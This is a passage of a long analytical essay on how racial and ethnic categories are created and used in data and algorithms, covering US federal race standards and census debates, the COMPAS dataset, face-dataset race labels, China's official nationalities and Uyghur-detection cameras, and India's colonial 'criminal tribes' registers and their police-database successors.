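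The revision is still formally in force, but the Trump administration has delayed it and is reconsidering it. OMB (2025) moved the compliance deadline from March to September 2029. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the government's chief statistician disclosed in December 2025 that a new review had begun. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. The Census Bureau had intended to use the new question in its largest survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027, but went back to the 1997 standard in May 2026. TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) found the change in a supplement to a federal notice. A dataset collected in 2027 may therefore put a Lebanese American under "White" or under "Middle Eastern or North African", depending on which agency collected it.

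### The race column in the COMPAS records

Machine-learning researchers usually took these categories from the race columns of public datasets rather than choosing them deliberately. One of the field's most common test datasets, Adult, comes from a 1994 federal survey. Its race column has the four races of the 1977 standard plus "Other".

The origin of the Broward County sheriff's records behind the COMPAS dispute is less certain. ProPublica's reporters kept 6,172 defendants for their main analysis. The file lists 3,175 of them as African-American, 2,103 as Caucasian, 509 as Hispanic, 343 as Other, 31 as Asian and 11 as Native American. The reporters found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS disputed the conclusion and reanalysed the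 same records, which many academics later reanalysed too.

For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters, how the county had classified people in the data's race column, and he said he did not know. Some police forces ask the person, some copy the entry from another state record, and some leave it to an officer's judgment. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told them that a person's recorded race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

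The county's list resembles the federal one, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that the 1977 directive is the reason. But the county's list has no category for Pacific Islanders, and it treats Hispanic as a race. Under the federal rules of the time, a Black Cuban defendant would have been both Black and Hispanic. The sheriff's file records only one of the two, and most later studies dropped the Hispanic group to compare Black defendants with white ones. A booking clerk who recorded such a defendant as Hispanic could therefore exclude them from the best-known comparison in the field.

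This limits ProPublica's result to people whom the sheriff's office recorded as Black, but it doesn't overturn it, because a gap of 45% to 23% is too wide for scattered clerical mistakes to have produced. If officers filled in the race column by looking at defendants, it may be the best one for studying how police treat people, because an officer who discriminates acts on what he sees. It would be a worse choice for comparing arrests with the county's population, since the census counts people by the race they report. An analyst needs to know how the column was filled in to tell which of these uses it suits.

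### Do face datasets agree about race?

The origin of race labels is clearer in datasets of faces, where annotators look at a photograph and choose a race. Many researchers apply the categories White, Black, East Asian and South Asian, which derive partly from the US census, to people all over the world. They then use the datasets to check whether face recognition works equally well for each group.

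Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether the same race labels mean the same thing in four such datasets. They trained one image classifier on each dataset, since a classifier should learn how the annotators assigned race, and then used all four to label the same faces. On unseen faces from its own dataset, a classifier matched the annotators between 81% and 93% of the time. On the other three datasets, the averages were between 72% and 81%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the datasets' labels have a good deal in common.

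The disagreement could mean that annotators used different rules, or only that one dataset lacked the kinds of faces found in another. To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. If a shortage of examples were the problem, the three classifiers from one dataset should have disagreed more than the four trained on full datasets, since each had seen far fewer faces. For three of the four datasets, they agreed more. This supports the explanation that annotators used different rules, but the average improvement in agreement was only 3% to 9%, and photographs from one source may also resemble one another in ways unrelated to race.

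They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which adapts the kappa used for the township maps to more than two raters. Average agreement was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. In the two datasets that have several pictures of each person, the classifiers consistently disagreed about certain individuals.

Khan and Fu suspected that the high agreement about Black faces came from a narrow idea of what a Black person looks like. They collected small sets of photographs from eight ethnic groups, two for each racial category, and ran the classifiers on them. The agreement scores for Koreans and Icelanders imply that Khan and Fu set the agreement expected by chance at one in four, because the usual formula breaks down when nearly every face gets the same answer. If so, a score can be converted into how often two of the classifiers gave the same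 answer.

| Group | Faces | Kappa | Two classifiers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 | 97% |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 | 96% |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 | 92% |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 | 78% |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 | 69% |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 | 60% |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 | 51% |

The classifiers agreed about Gambians and often disagreed about Ethiopians, though both groups are African. A company could show that its software works as well on "Black" faces as on others and still not know how it performs on Ethiopians. The photo sets are small and hand-picked, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. Khan and Fu also count either result as support for their argument, treating low agreement as a sign that a category is incoherent and high agreement as a sign of stereotyping. The ethnic groups are better evidence, because they show classifiers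 applying the same category consistently to some of its supposed members and inconsistently to others.

Some researchers avoid the problem by labelling visible traits instead. In Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru classified faces by skin tone because they considered race labels too unstable. Skin-tone labels are useful for testing whether a camera fails on dark skin, but would be less useful for testing a hiring model that doesn't use images of faces.

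### How fairness papers justify their categories

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, studied how researchers use race. From all the papers in the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing, they selected those whose abstracts mentioned fairness, bias or something similar and whose text discussed race. They dropped five short abstracts, which left 60 papers. Abdu then coded each one line by line for how it defined race and what reasons it gave.

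Few papers described how they had chosen their categories, and even fewer justified the choice. Some switched between different ideas of race, such as legal status and appearance, within a single analysis. The categories often followed American discrimination law, as critics had already said, but Abdu and colleagues concluded that the values of computer science mattered just as much. Computer scientists prize methods that work for any dataset. The usual definition of demographic parity compares a group labelled A = 0 with a group labelled A = 1, and the mathematics is the same whether A stands for race, sex or left-handedness, so an author proving a theorem about A has no professional reason to ask who assigned the labels.

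One person did all the coding, and the researchers do not claim that their findings extend beyond the sample. The papers also appeared before or alongside the main critiques of racial categories, so authors may have become more careful since. But the sample comes from a conference devoted to fairness, where one would expect more care than elsewhere in machine learning.

### Finding segregation without racial labels

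Benthall and Haynes think better documentation would not solve a deeper problem, which is that racial categories are unequal by nature because the state and other institutions created them to rank people. They argue that designers who ignore race will reproduce the inequality in the data, but that building race into software helps preserve the categories, even if the aim is fairness.

One proposal is to use unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without existing labels, to measure the segregation that sustains race. A program would examine where people live or whom they know and identify the characteristics by which society has separated them, such as appearance, class and family origin. It would then group people by those characteristics, and the developer would apply a fairness constraint to the resulting groups. If the segregation faded, the groups would too, whereas an official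 category would remain in use.

Hanna and colleagues agree with this diagnosis and like that the method targets a particular inequality, but they reject the remedy. They argue that people's lives depend on the race others assign them, so a measure that replaces race misses what it was supposed to detect. They also doubt that groups based on housing would make sense for courts, schools or jobs, where race works differently. In their view, people would read the new groups as races anyway, as customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results despite geneticists' warnings.

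A hypothetical example shows how much the housing objection matters. In a moderately segregated town, an employer hires 20% of 100 Black applicants and 40% of 200 white applicants, a risk ratio of 0.5. The program detects one segregated district, home to 45 of the Black applicants and 35 of the white ones. The employer hires 9 + 14 = 23 of the 80 applicants from the district, or 29%, and 11 + 66 = 77 of the 220 from elsewhere, or 35%. The ratio of these two rates is 0.82, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule while hiring Black applicants at half the white rate.

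Benthall and Haynes could answer that they want to reduce segregation, and that proving an employer discriminates is a separate task. Their groups might work better than census categories for a city deciding where to build schools or a platform deciding which neighbours to introduce to each other, since they would follow actual patterns of segregation. For an audit, Hanna and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the employer in the example discriminates by race, and an auditor can detect that only with a record of race, even a crude one.

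### The case for keeping the categories

MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, told the Census Bureau that it depends on reliable census data to investigate voting complaints and to bring and win cases. Officials who discriminate rarely state their reasons, so lawyers often have to show a pattern, which requires comparing groups. The same data can reveal unfairness that nobody intended. A former adviser on the federal standard told TPM that data collected under it had shown that fewer Black and Latino households than expected were receiving food assistance.

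Auditors who infer race afterwards still need an official count. American auditors who estimate race from surnames, as the statistician in the medical schemes inquiry did, usually rely on Census Bureau tables of how people with each surname described themselves. Without a new count, those tables would go out of date, and auditors would have no good way to check their estimates.

The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (September 2026) proposed dropping race from the 2030 census on the grounds that the count should be "colorblind" and free of "immaterial personal characteristics". The American Community Survey could still collect race data, but it covers only a sample of households. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) summarises the sociologist Paul Starr's warning that most other surveys check their samples against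 the census, and that birth, death and disease rates depend on its population counts.

Other sources of race data and the rules for using them are also at risk. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces discrimination law at work, voted to end the rule that makes large employers report their workers' race and sex, according to Hill (2026), in *EEOC Race And Sex Reporting Almost A Wrap Thanks To Trump's Administration*. Those reports cover about 50 million workers. New York City's law on automated hiring tools takes the groups for its bias audits from the same federal rule, so auditors may soon be using categories that the government no longer collects. That month, the federal personnel office also dropped the 1978 hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to Miller and McDonald (2026), in *Trump admin's push to scrap DEI in federal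 government takes landmark step*.

The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the current OMB director, Russ Vought, argued in May 2026 that the federal government should not sort people into racial groups, because without such a scheme no one could set racial targets or defend racially drawn voting districts. Posel's worry that each new use of South Africa's old racial categories makes them seem natural is a more sympathetic version of the same objection. But American employers and police officers classified people by race long before OMB issued its categories in 1977, and dropping the categories would not make them stop. The stronger case is for keeping the categories and recording with each label who assigned it and how.

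Ending the question might not end official classification. When the Census Bureau uses administrative data, it already combines government and other records to work out people's race, and Contreras notes that the Bureau's proposal does not make clear whether such records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, officials would again be deciding each person's race from a file. This would have no legal consequences for the person, but they would have no chance to correct it on the form. The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 public comments filed by 2 November. In an outside analysis of the first 52,424 published, 86% opposed the proposal, though commenters are not a representative sample. The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics for 2030 by 1 April 2027.

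## China's official nationalities and face-recognition labels

A Chinese identity card states the holder's *minzu*, or official nationality. The 56 nationalities on the official list are the Han, who make up more than nine-tenths of the population, and 55 minorities. Chinese researchers have trained software to predict the nationality on the card from a photograph of the face. Police have sought cameras that pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the north-western region of Xinjiang. The list began with a census question that at first let people name their own group, much like the one India plans for 2027.

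### Four hundred names and a congress

In the first census of the People's Republic, in 1953 and 1954, people gave more than 400 names for their nationality. More than half came from Yunnan, a province on the south-western border, and the state eventually recognised only 25 of the Yunnan names. These figures come from *Coming to Terms with the Nation*, the historian Thomas Mullaney's study of how the state shortened the list, and are reprinted in *China Census Time* (Humes, 2010).

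The long list was a political problem because the government had promised every nationality at least one seat in the new National People's Congress, due to meet in autumn 1954. Minorities were about 6% of the population, as the historian Edward Black notes in his *Book Review* of Mullaney (2013), but one seat for each of 400 names would have given them at least a third of the roughly 1,200 seats.

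The promise went back to the civil war. The Nationalists, who governed China before 1949, held that everyone belonged to a single Chinese nation. The Communists needed allies against them and offered autonomy to Yi, Tibetan and Muslim leaders during the Long March, their retreat of 1934–35. The anthropologist Uradyn Bulag recounts this in *Nationality / Minzu*, published in Made in China Journal. He argues that after 1949 the purpose of recognition changed to making minorities legible to the state and tying them to it. Recognised groups received autonomous areas, but the Communist Party kept control there. Of all the Party secretaries in the five largest autonomous regions, he found only one who was not Han. Officials needed a list of nationalities because of the promise, and they wanted a short one partly because they wished to keep control.

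### A short expedition

In 1954 the government sent a small team of ethnologists and linguists to Yunnan. Mullaney's 2011 book reconstructs their work from declassified files and interviews with participants. Fourteen minorities in the province were already recognized, so the team mostly asked whether the other groups could join larger ones. Party officials wanted mergers, and the researchers, who preferred simple classifications for professional reasons, did not object.

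The ethnologists who drew up the categories had only a few months, and they borrowed a method from a British traveller, H. R. Davies. While looking for a railway route through Yunnan in the 1890s, Davies recorded how each community said a list of common words and grouped communities whose words were similar, whatever their customs. Chinese ethnologists had adopted his method before the revolution, and the same scholars now worked for the Communists. Mullaney therefore credits the categories mainly to specialists, according to Horbinski's *Book review* (2014), a set of chapter-by-chapter notes.

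Officially, the team had to apply Stalin's definition of a nationality, which required a common language, territory, economy and culture. Many Yunnan communities could not meet it, and under Marxist theory people who had not reached capitalism could not be full nationalities. Lin Yaohua, one of the researchers, avoided this problem by classifying groups according to what they could become. Two peoples with related languages could share a nationality if the state seemed able to unite them later. Such a label was partly a prediction of a union that the state intended to bring about.

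Black thinks Mullaney overstates how far Marxist doctrine constrained the team, because practical needs usually override doctrine. But in Lin's solution, which Mullaney describes at length, doctrine gave way to practical needs, so their views are closer than Black suggests.

The researchers also had to get people to accept the mergers. They held "investigation meetings", a form of group interview that Mao had developed, and relied on local leaders to persuade their communities. Some of the groups that met to discuss a shared identity could not understand each other without translators. Mullaney says the state helped the researchers "secure the consent of the categorized". The meetings gave people more of a say than South Africa's classifiers did, but they are weak evidence that people agreed, because the leaders depended on the new government and groups were rarely offered the chance to keep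 a separate name.

By 1954 the state had recognised 38 minorities, according to the online reference work *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954*. The state recognised the last minority, the Jino of Yunnan, in 1979. Mullaney thinks that if the team had followed older models, China would probably have more than 56 nationalities today.

Chinese officials put some groups under "yet to be classified", a category that still held more than 800,000 people in the 2020 census. They counted others as part of a larger group. *Who Are We?* (2019) describes the Malimasa of Yunnan, who have no official recognition but whose sense of identity keeps changing. *Decoding China's ethnic minority* notes that the single label Gaoshan covers 16 indigenous peoples whom Taiwan's government recognises separately.

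Mullaney also argues that the accuracy of the 1954 classification "has changed over time". People born since then have grown up with one of the 56 names on their papers, and more and more of them regard that name as their own. Hacking's looping effect has made the official labels fit better without anyone changing them, so a good fit today does not show that the researchers found groups that already existed.

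The argument that these labels come from an unjust system is weaker than it is for apartheid's labels. No court or government has condemned the 1954 project, and minorities gained legal rights through it. But it was coercive in that nobody could decline the outcome, and the state later used one of the official categories, Uyghur, to choose people for surveillance. The Yunnan team did not create that category. Xinjiang's government had adopted the name in the 1930s, and neither Uyghurs nor Tibetans needed a survey to be recognised. They are, however, recorded in the same register as the Yunnan groups, and their entries pass from parent to child under the same rules.

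### What the card records

China's rules on registering citizens' nationality, in force since January 2016, define it as a name that the state has formally confirmed and the police have entered in the household register. A child can take only the father's or the mother's nationality. The rules also count adoptive parents, and step-parents who raise the child, as parents. If the parents' nationalities differ, they choose one in a signed joint application, and the rules don't require them to choose the same one for every child. People can change to the other parent's nationality once, within two years of turning 18. Two levels of the ethnic affairs bureaucracy must approve the change, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal or sue.

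South Africa moved towards the same principle in 1967, when it made a child's race depend on the parents' entries. But the Chinese rules allow a choice. Wang Li and Zhou Siyao (2024) estimated in *Population Research* that about 8.57 million children were born to mixed couples between 2010 and 2020. Of those with one Han parent, 79% were registered as minorities. Such choices added a net 1.95 million people to the minorities, about a tenth of the new minority population in that decade.

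Minority status can bring extra points in university entrance exams, and for years it also exempted many families from the strictest birth limits. In 1990 state media reported that about five million people were seeking to change their nationality. Officials cited fraudulent changes as one reason for the stricter 2016 rules.

The nationality on an identity card is an assigned status based partly on descent. A 19-year-old woman can change her official nationality from Han to Tibetan within weeks, without any change in her face.

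### A classifier for three nationalities

In August 2018 a Wiley journal published Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* online. Four of its five authors worked in China, and the fifth, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia. They had built a dataset from photographs of 300 students aged 18 to 22 at Dalian Minzu University, a university for ethnic minorities in north-eastern China. A hundred were Uyghur, a hundred were Tibetan and a hundred were from China's Korean minority. The students faced the camera under controlled light. The team took more than 7,000 pictures, according to Coda Story, an online magazine that covered the dispute over the paper.

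The program compared a new face with the labelled ones. In the usual version of this method, the training photographs form the columns of a matrix D, the new photograph is a vector y, and the program looks for the weights w that best rebuild y as a mixture of training faces:

minimise ‖y − Dw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The second term, whose strength λ the developer sets, discourages very large weights. The program then approximates the face using each group's columns and weights alone. For the Uyghur students, with columns Dᵤ and weights wᵤ, the error is ‖y − Dᵤwᵤ‖. The program predicts the group with the smallest error.

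Recognizing ethnicity from whole faces worked badly, so Wang and colleagues measured distances between points on the face and used the most informative ones to mark out three T-shaped regions. The best region, which covers the eyes, nose and mouth, gave an accuracy of 78%, according to *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* by IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance.

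Guessing among three equal groups would be right a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.78 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.67, so the program clearly did better than guessing. But the 7,000 pictures show only 300 students, about 23 pictures each, and pictures of the same person are nearly identical. If the sample is counted as 300 students, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The accuracy figure is even less reliable if pictures of the same student appear in both the training and the test data, because a program that rebuilds faces from other faces can then find the student and copy the label.

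It is also unusual to predict this label from a face, because Chinese universities already know each student's nationality from official papers, and students who are asked will normally give the same answer. If the program labels a student Korean and her card lists her as Tibetan, it has failed to match her registration. But she may have a Korean mother and a Tibetan father, and her parents may have registered her under his nationality. Even a program that read faces perfectly would make such "errors", because her parents' choice doesn't change her appearance. The number of these errors depends on how many students have parents of different nationalities.

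The 78% result is evidence that the three groups differ on average in appearance, as populations that have lived thousands of kilometres apart do. It does not prove that the nationalities are biologically distinct. To show that the official boundaries follow physical differences, a researcher would have to compare neighbours, such as Uyghurs with Uzbeks, or Koreans with Han from the same towns. The study included no Han students, so the program can only label a Han face Uyghur, Tibetan or Korean. The Xinjiang Documentation Project at the University of British Columbia sees this kind of research as scientific racism because it treats minorities as physically set apart from the Han.

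Face shape may also not account for all of the 78%. Students who grew up on the Tibetan plateau have had more sun and wind on their skin than students from the north-eastern lowlands, so the program may be recognising where students grew up. If so, it would misjudge a Tibetan raised in Dalian. The students' narrow age range prevents the program from using age as a clue, but it also leaves the program's performance on children and old people unknown. Clothing matters less because the T-shaped regions exclude collars and headscarves, though they still include make-up and facial hair.

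A more serious worry is that the team may have photographed the groups in different sessions, in which case differences in lamps or lenses would separate them as effectively as any feature of the face. A test on new students, photographed together with one camera, would largely resolve this. Such a test is worthwhile because, in Khan and Fu's comparison of American-style race labels, classifiers did noticeably worse on other datasets than on those they were trained on.

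Other Chinese teams have reported higher figures. *Skull ethnic classification by combining skull auxiliary image with deep learning* cites an accuracy of 90.95% for Tibetan, Uyghur and Zhuang faces. Many people classed as Zhuang did not think of themselves as one group before the state recognised the Zhuang in the 1950s. Members of the Dalian team published further work, including Zhang, Duan and colleagues' *Research of Face Ethnic Features from Manifold Structure* (2018), with money from the national science foundation.

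### Complaints and retractions

Few people noticed the Wiley paper until May 2019, when Os Keyes, a doctoral student, posted its abstract on Twitter. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, then pressed for a retraction. That November Wiley defended the article, saying that it was about a technology and not its use, and that research on face recognition gained from "expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". IPVM replied that the paper was about recognising ethnicity. This was a good argument, because Wang and colleagues had found that their T-shaped regions did not work for recognising individuals. They had also written that face recognition had potential in "border control, customs check, and public security" (quoted by Kirsty Needham, Reuters, 2021).

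In August 2021 Curtin University found that Liu had breached the Australian research code by failing to get informed consent and ethics approval, and it asked Wiley to retract the paper. By then Liu had resigned and moved to Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. IPVM obtained the consent form. It was undated and unsigned, and it did not tell students that the study would try to identify their ethnicity. Dalian Minzu University's approval letter was dated two months after the team had submitted the paper.

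Wiley first warned readers about the dataset in an *Expression of Concern* (2020). In a January 2022 note, it removed Curtin's name but recorded that the authors did have approval from Dalian. The *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) set out doubts about the photographs. The authors had dated them to 2014, but pictures from the same set seem to appear in papers from 2010 and 2012. One figure also matched a figure in another article, without citation or permission. Wiley had not retracted the paper when the correction appeared in March 2024.

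The IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many computing journals, did retract a separate study based on the same faces, saying that the database no longer existed and that the authors had not answered its question about consent. Lack of consent or ethics approval is also the usual reason for retraction at other publishers. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's copy of *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* describes a journal that withdrew a study of Uyghur residents in August 2023 because its authors had not obtained proper approval.

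These are sound reasons to withdraw a paper, but they don't address the main objection. Moreau argued that nobody should build models for tracking groups as vulnerable as Uyghurs and Tibetans. A team that had signed forms and filed its paperwork on time could train the same classifier and still satisfy every rule the journals enforced.

### Police use

Human Rights Watch (2019) published a detailed account of how police software works in Xinjiang, where it says 13 million Turkic Muslims have faced heightened repression under the government's "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". In early 2018 researchers obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about people and flags those it rates as threats. They took the app apart to see what information it requested.

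Officials used the app to record details from a person's blood type to the colour of their car. It prompted them to investigate people who had stopped using a smartphone, avoided their neighbours or used an unusual amount of electricity. The police detained some of the people the platform flagged and sent them to political education camps. The government describes the camps as re-education centres meant to suppress a terrorist movement, according to an extract from *Nature* that the Genetic Literacy Project republished in 2020.

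None of this required a program that guesses ethnicity, because officials can read a person's nationality on their identity card. Human Rights Watch at first reported that the app used face recognition from Megvii, a Beijing company, but corrected this after finding that the code did not function. Software for spotting Uyghurs is useful to police when they have a face on camera but no card, especially in cities where few Uyghurs live.

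In April 2019, the New York Times reported that police in Hangzhou, Wenzhou and the coastal province of Fujian were using face recognition to look for Uyghurs. The China Project's *'Automated racism'* summarises the findings. In one month, a system in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, checked 500,000 times whether residents were Uyghur. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018, and one tender from Shaanxi province specified that cameras should distinguish "Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes". Paul Mozur, who wrote the Times article, noted that people have to choose which social categories the software uses. Two of his sources said that the systems made mistakes and that accuracy depended on light and camera position.

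In December 2020, IPVM and the Washington Post reported on a Huawei document from January 2018. Huawei and Megvii had tested a camera system that estimated the age, sex and ethnicity of faces in a crowd and could send a "Uyghur alarm". IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* quotes Huawei's response that the report "is simply a test and it has not seen real-world application". Megvii's spokesman told the Post that its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups, according to Android Central's *Huawei reportedly tested a facial recognition system that targeted Uighur minorities*. That claim is hard to reconcile with a test that included an alarm for Uyghurs. A European executive at Huawei resigned soon after the article appeared.

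Conor Healy of IPVM (2021) told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that government tenders commonly required Uyghur detection. He also described systems from Dahua and Hikvision, two of the largest makers of security cameras. A tender shows what police asked for, and a test report shows that a company thought the feature worked. The 500,000 checks in Sanmenxia are better evidence of use, though the count doesn't measure the system's accuracy.

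Most alarms would be false simply because few of the people passing the camera are Uyghur. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 people who pass are Uyghur, and the software flags 78% of them and 11% of everyone else. These rates come from the Dalian figure, assuming its errors are spread evenly. The software would raise 78 correct alarms and 10,989 false ones. Even if it flagged 99% of Uyghurs and only 1% of others, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by ten to one. Better software would reduce the number of people stopped by mistake, but it would also help the police single out Uyghurs more reliably.

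The evidence on ethnic alarms dates from 2018 to 2021, so it does not show how many police forces still use them in 2026. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, Dahua and Megvii over their role in Xinjiang. China's national rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025, but they exempt research and the training of algorithms, the stage at which a nationality becomes a target label. In January 2025 Shanghai's ethnic and religious affairs bureau still listed the 2016 registration rules, which supply the labels, among the laws in force.

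## From "criminal tribes" to police databases in India

Chinese police wanted software that could pick out Uyghurs because people in a crowd do not show their identity cards. Indian police stations already keep files on the people they mean to watch, and some of these files record caste. The practice goes back to a colonial law of 1871 that let officials declare a whole community criminal. India repealed that law in 1952, but police kept registering many of the same people under new laws. The government has since been moving police records into a national computer network.

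### Declaring a tribe criminal

Under *The Criminal Tribes' Act, 1871*, a provincial government that had "reason to believe" a tribe, gang or class was "addicted to the systematic commission of non-bailable offences" reported the group to the Governor-General and his council, who ran British India. The report gave the government's reasons and explained how the group would earn a living under the restrictions. If the Governor-General and council agreed, the province printed a notice in its gazette, and the group became a criminal tribe in law. The Act did not require a trial or conviction. It first applied in Punjab, the North-Western Provinces and Oudh, and from 1911 in all of British India.

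A magistrate could then summon the members and enter them in a register. Anyone who stayed away had to prove a lawful excuse or face prosecution. The rules could confine registered people to a village, make them answer a roll-call and forbid them to leave without a pass. Breaking a rule could mean six months in prison with hard labour, a fine or a whipping, and a second breach could mean up to a year in prison. Any policeman or village watchman could arrest a registered person found outside the limits without a pass. Headmen and landowners had to report departures and suspicious arrivals, and failing to do so was an offence.

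The Act left almost no way to challenge a tribe's declaration as criminal or a person's entry in the register. No court could question whether the government had followed the procedure for declaring a tribe criminal, because the gazette notice was "conclusive proof" that the Act applied. A person could complain about their own entry only to the magistrate responsible for the register, who could keep or erase the name as he saw fit and had to record his grounds only if he erased it. His superior, the Commissioner, could review the decision. South Africans who objected to their race classification, by contrast, could take the case to the Supreme Court.

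### Who was on the list in Punjab

Sarah Gandee's doctoral thesis, *The "Criminal Tribe" and Independence* (2018), draws on police correspondence, annual reports and petitions from Punjab. The first notices, in the 1870s and 1880s, named whole communities such as the Sansis and Bawarias, many of whom moved from place to place. One official in Rawalpindi thought conviction statistics were a poor guide to whether a group belonged on the list, because "a Sansi is a Sansi wherever he is".

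Later notices covered smaller groups, often because of a local complaint. In 1887 headmen near a Mahtam village petitioned against the Mahtams, saying they had always stolen crops. A 1904 notice covered 27 males of a single Sikh family. In 1914 the Punjab government's legal adviser admitted that a criminal tribe under the Act was "to some extent an artificial body created by the Act". By the 1920s officials were also using the Act against gangs whose members came from several castes.

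The same people could also go on and off the list. The government listed the Sansis of Gujrat district as a criminal tribe in 1874, released them from surveillance in 1885 because there were few of them and they had behaved well, and restricted them again in 1900. In 1912 the head of the Punjab police decided that the Pernas, who lived mainly by prostitution, were not a criminal tribe, but officials later changed their minds as the government began to suppress prostitution.

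Registration could ruin a livelihood. In 1920 Bawaria farmers from the village of Khara, near Lahore, petitioned the government because they could not leave home at night without the headman's written permission. When two of them asked to go out for their turn to use the canal water, the headman refused and their crops withered.

The Act also made the people it registered look more criminal, because breaking its rules was itself an offence. Offences under the Act accounted for 69% of the convictions of registered people in Punjab in 1917 and 75% in 1918. Of the 167 convictions of Sansis that police recorded in 1934, 103 were under the Act. A man who had never stolen anything could get a criminal record by going to market without a pass. A model trained to predict "convicted" from these files would largely have learned to identify who was on the register.

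The department in charge praised its own work by reporting that the share of registered people convicted in a year had fallen from 10.8% in 1916 to 2.8% in 1934. No result could count against the controls, because the department could cite a high rate to justify them and a falling rate to show that they worked.

From 1924 a person could challenge their registration, and district magistrates could exempt individuals. When the Ahiris of Rohtak asked for exemption in 1937 and 1938, police had to check each person's convictions, work and reputation, although the government had declared the whole group a criminal tribe. By 1946 nearly 24,000 people in Punjab had won exemption. They still had to carry a permit, and could be put back on the register if they lost it. In 1937 an official reported a trade in the permits of people who had died.

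Estimates of the number of criminal tribes vary because officials kept changing the list. A government committee of 1949–50 counted 136 ethnic groups, besides the mixed gangs, with a combined population of 2,268,348. Later estimates reach about 200 groups. Far fewer people were registered. In Punjab, officials put the criminal tribes at roughly 150,000 people before 1947, but registered only 18,401 in 1934.

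Historians disagree about whether the British invented the category. Sanjay Nigam and Henry Schwarz treat it as a colonial construction, while Anastasia Piliavsky has traced the idea of "robber castes" to medieval and early modern India. Meena Radhakrishna found that the Koravas of Madras, who traded salt, acquired their criminal reputation only after colonial economic changes had made them destitute. These findings are compatible because the Act covered communities with different histories. Under any of these accounts, an individual's entry was not a record of anything that person did.

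### Repeal and replacement

Independent India kept the Act for five years, then repealed it on 31 August 1952. The communities that had been listed under it by gazette notice became "denotified" tribes. The committee of 1949–50 had found general agreement that the Act should be repealed because it branded people as criminals by birth. But many police officers and settlement supervisors had told the committee they wanted to keep some of the Act's powers, and it recommended a new law against habitual offenders of any community.

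Punjab's habitual offenders law took effect on the day the Criminal Tribes Act was repealed. Gandee found that 14 of its 25 sections came straight from the 1924 version of the old Act and another four were only slightly changed. The government used the old Act's rules until it finished writing new ones in 1955. Under the new law, officials could still restrict people's movements and make them report regularly. Police kept each person's fingerprints, footprints and photograph in triplicate.

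The main difference was the test for registration, which now defined a habitual offender as someone with more than two prison sentences in five years, adding up to at least twelve months. Punjab's chief minister, Bhim Sen Sachar, estimated that the new law would cover no more than 100 of the roughly 1,000 people still under the old one. In Delhi, which borrowed Madras's law, officials reviewed 117 registered people and found that only 20 met the new definition. In law this was a large improvement, because a relative's conviction no longer counted against anyone.

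But the change was smaller in practice. Under the Madras law as Delhi applied it, a conviction under one section of the Criminal Tribes Act could help put a person on the new register. In December 1953 Delhi police told people from an old criminal-tribe colony that new local rules would bring them back under control. Three of them protested that the rules covered "many innocent and exempted persons". In Madras, old settlements began to hold habitual offenders, and the former inmates stayed on. Of the 1,263 residents of one settlement in 1950, 1,256 belonged to the former criminal tribes.

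Attitudes changed slowly too. In 1951 Delhi's chief commissioner called every adult member of a criminal tribe "a potential criminal". In January 1954, seventeen months after the repeal, the Times of India reported that police in four states were working together to uncover "a new criminal tribe".

### How an entry is made in Bhopal

The colonial government listed the Pardhis, an indigenous community of traditionally semi-nomadic hunters in central India, as a criminal tribe. *Settled Habits, New Tricks* (Bokil, Khare et al., 2021) describes fieldwork among Pardhis and police in Bhopal, the capital of Madhya Pradesh. Bokil, Khare and their colleagues are lawyers and researchers, most of them from a group that campaigns for police accountability.

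On the evening of 15 June 2019, the head of the Kolar Road police station told his officers that car thefts were rising. He said the thieves were local Pardhis and ordered officers to visit the Pardhi settlement at night and detain anyone who was outside. Police would add "suspicious activity" to the file of each person detained. Such an entry records that someone was outdoors in a Pardhi settlement during a sweep, but anyone who opens the file later may treat it as a reason for further suspicion.

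Police stations across India keep registers of habitual offenders, whom police call "history-sheeters". The entries cover caste, address, identifying marks, property, associates, habits and favourite places. At Govindpura station in Bhopal, officers showed the researchers an informal record that they sign at least once a fortnight to confirm that they have personally checked on everyone listed. The state's police regulations allow these registers but do not limit what goes into them.

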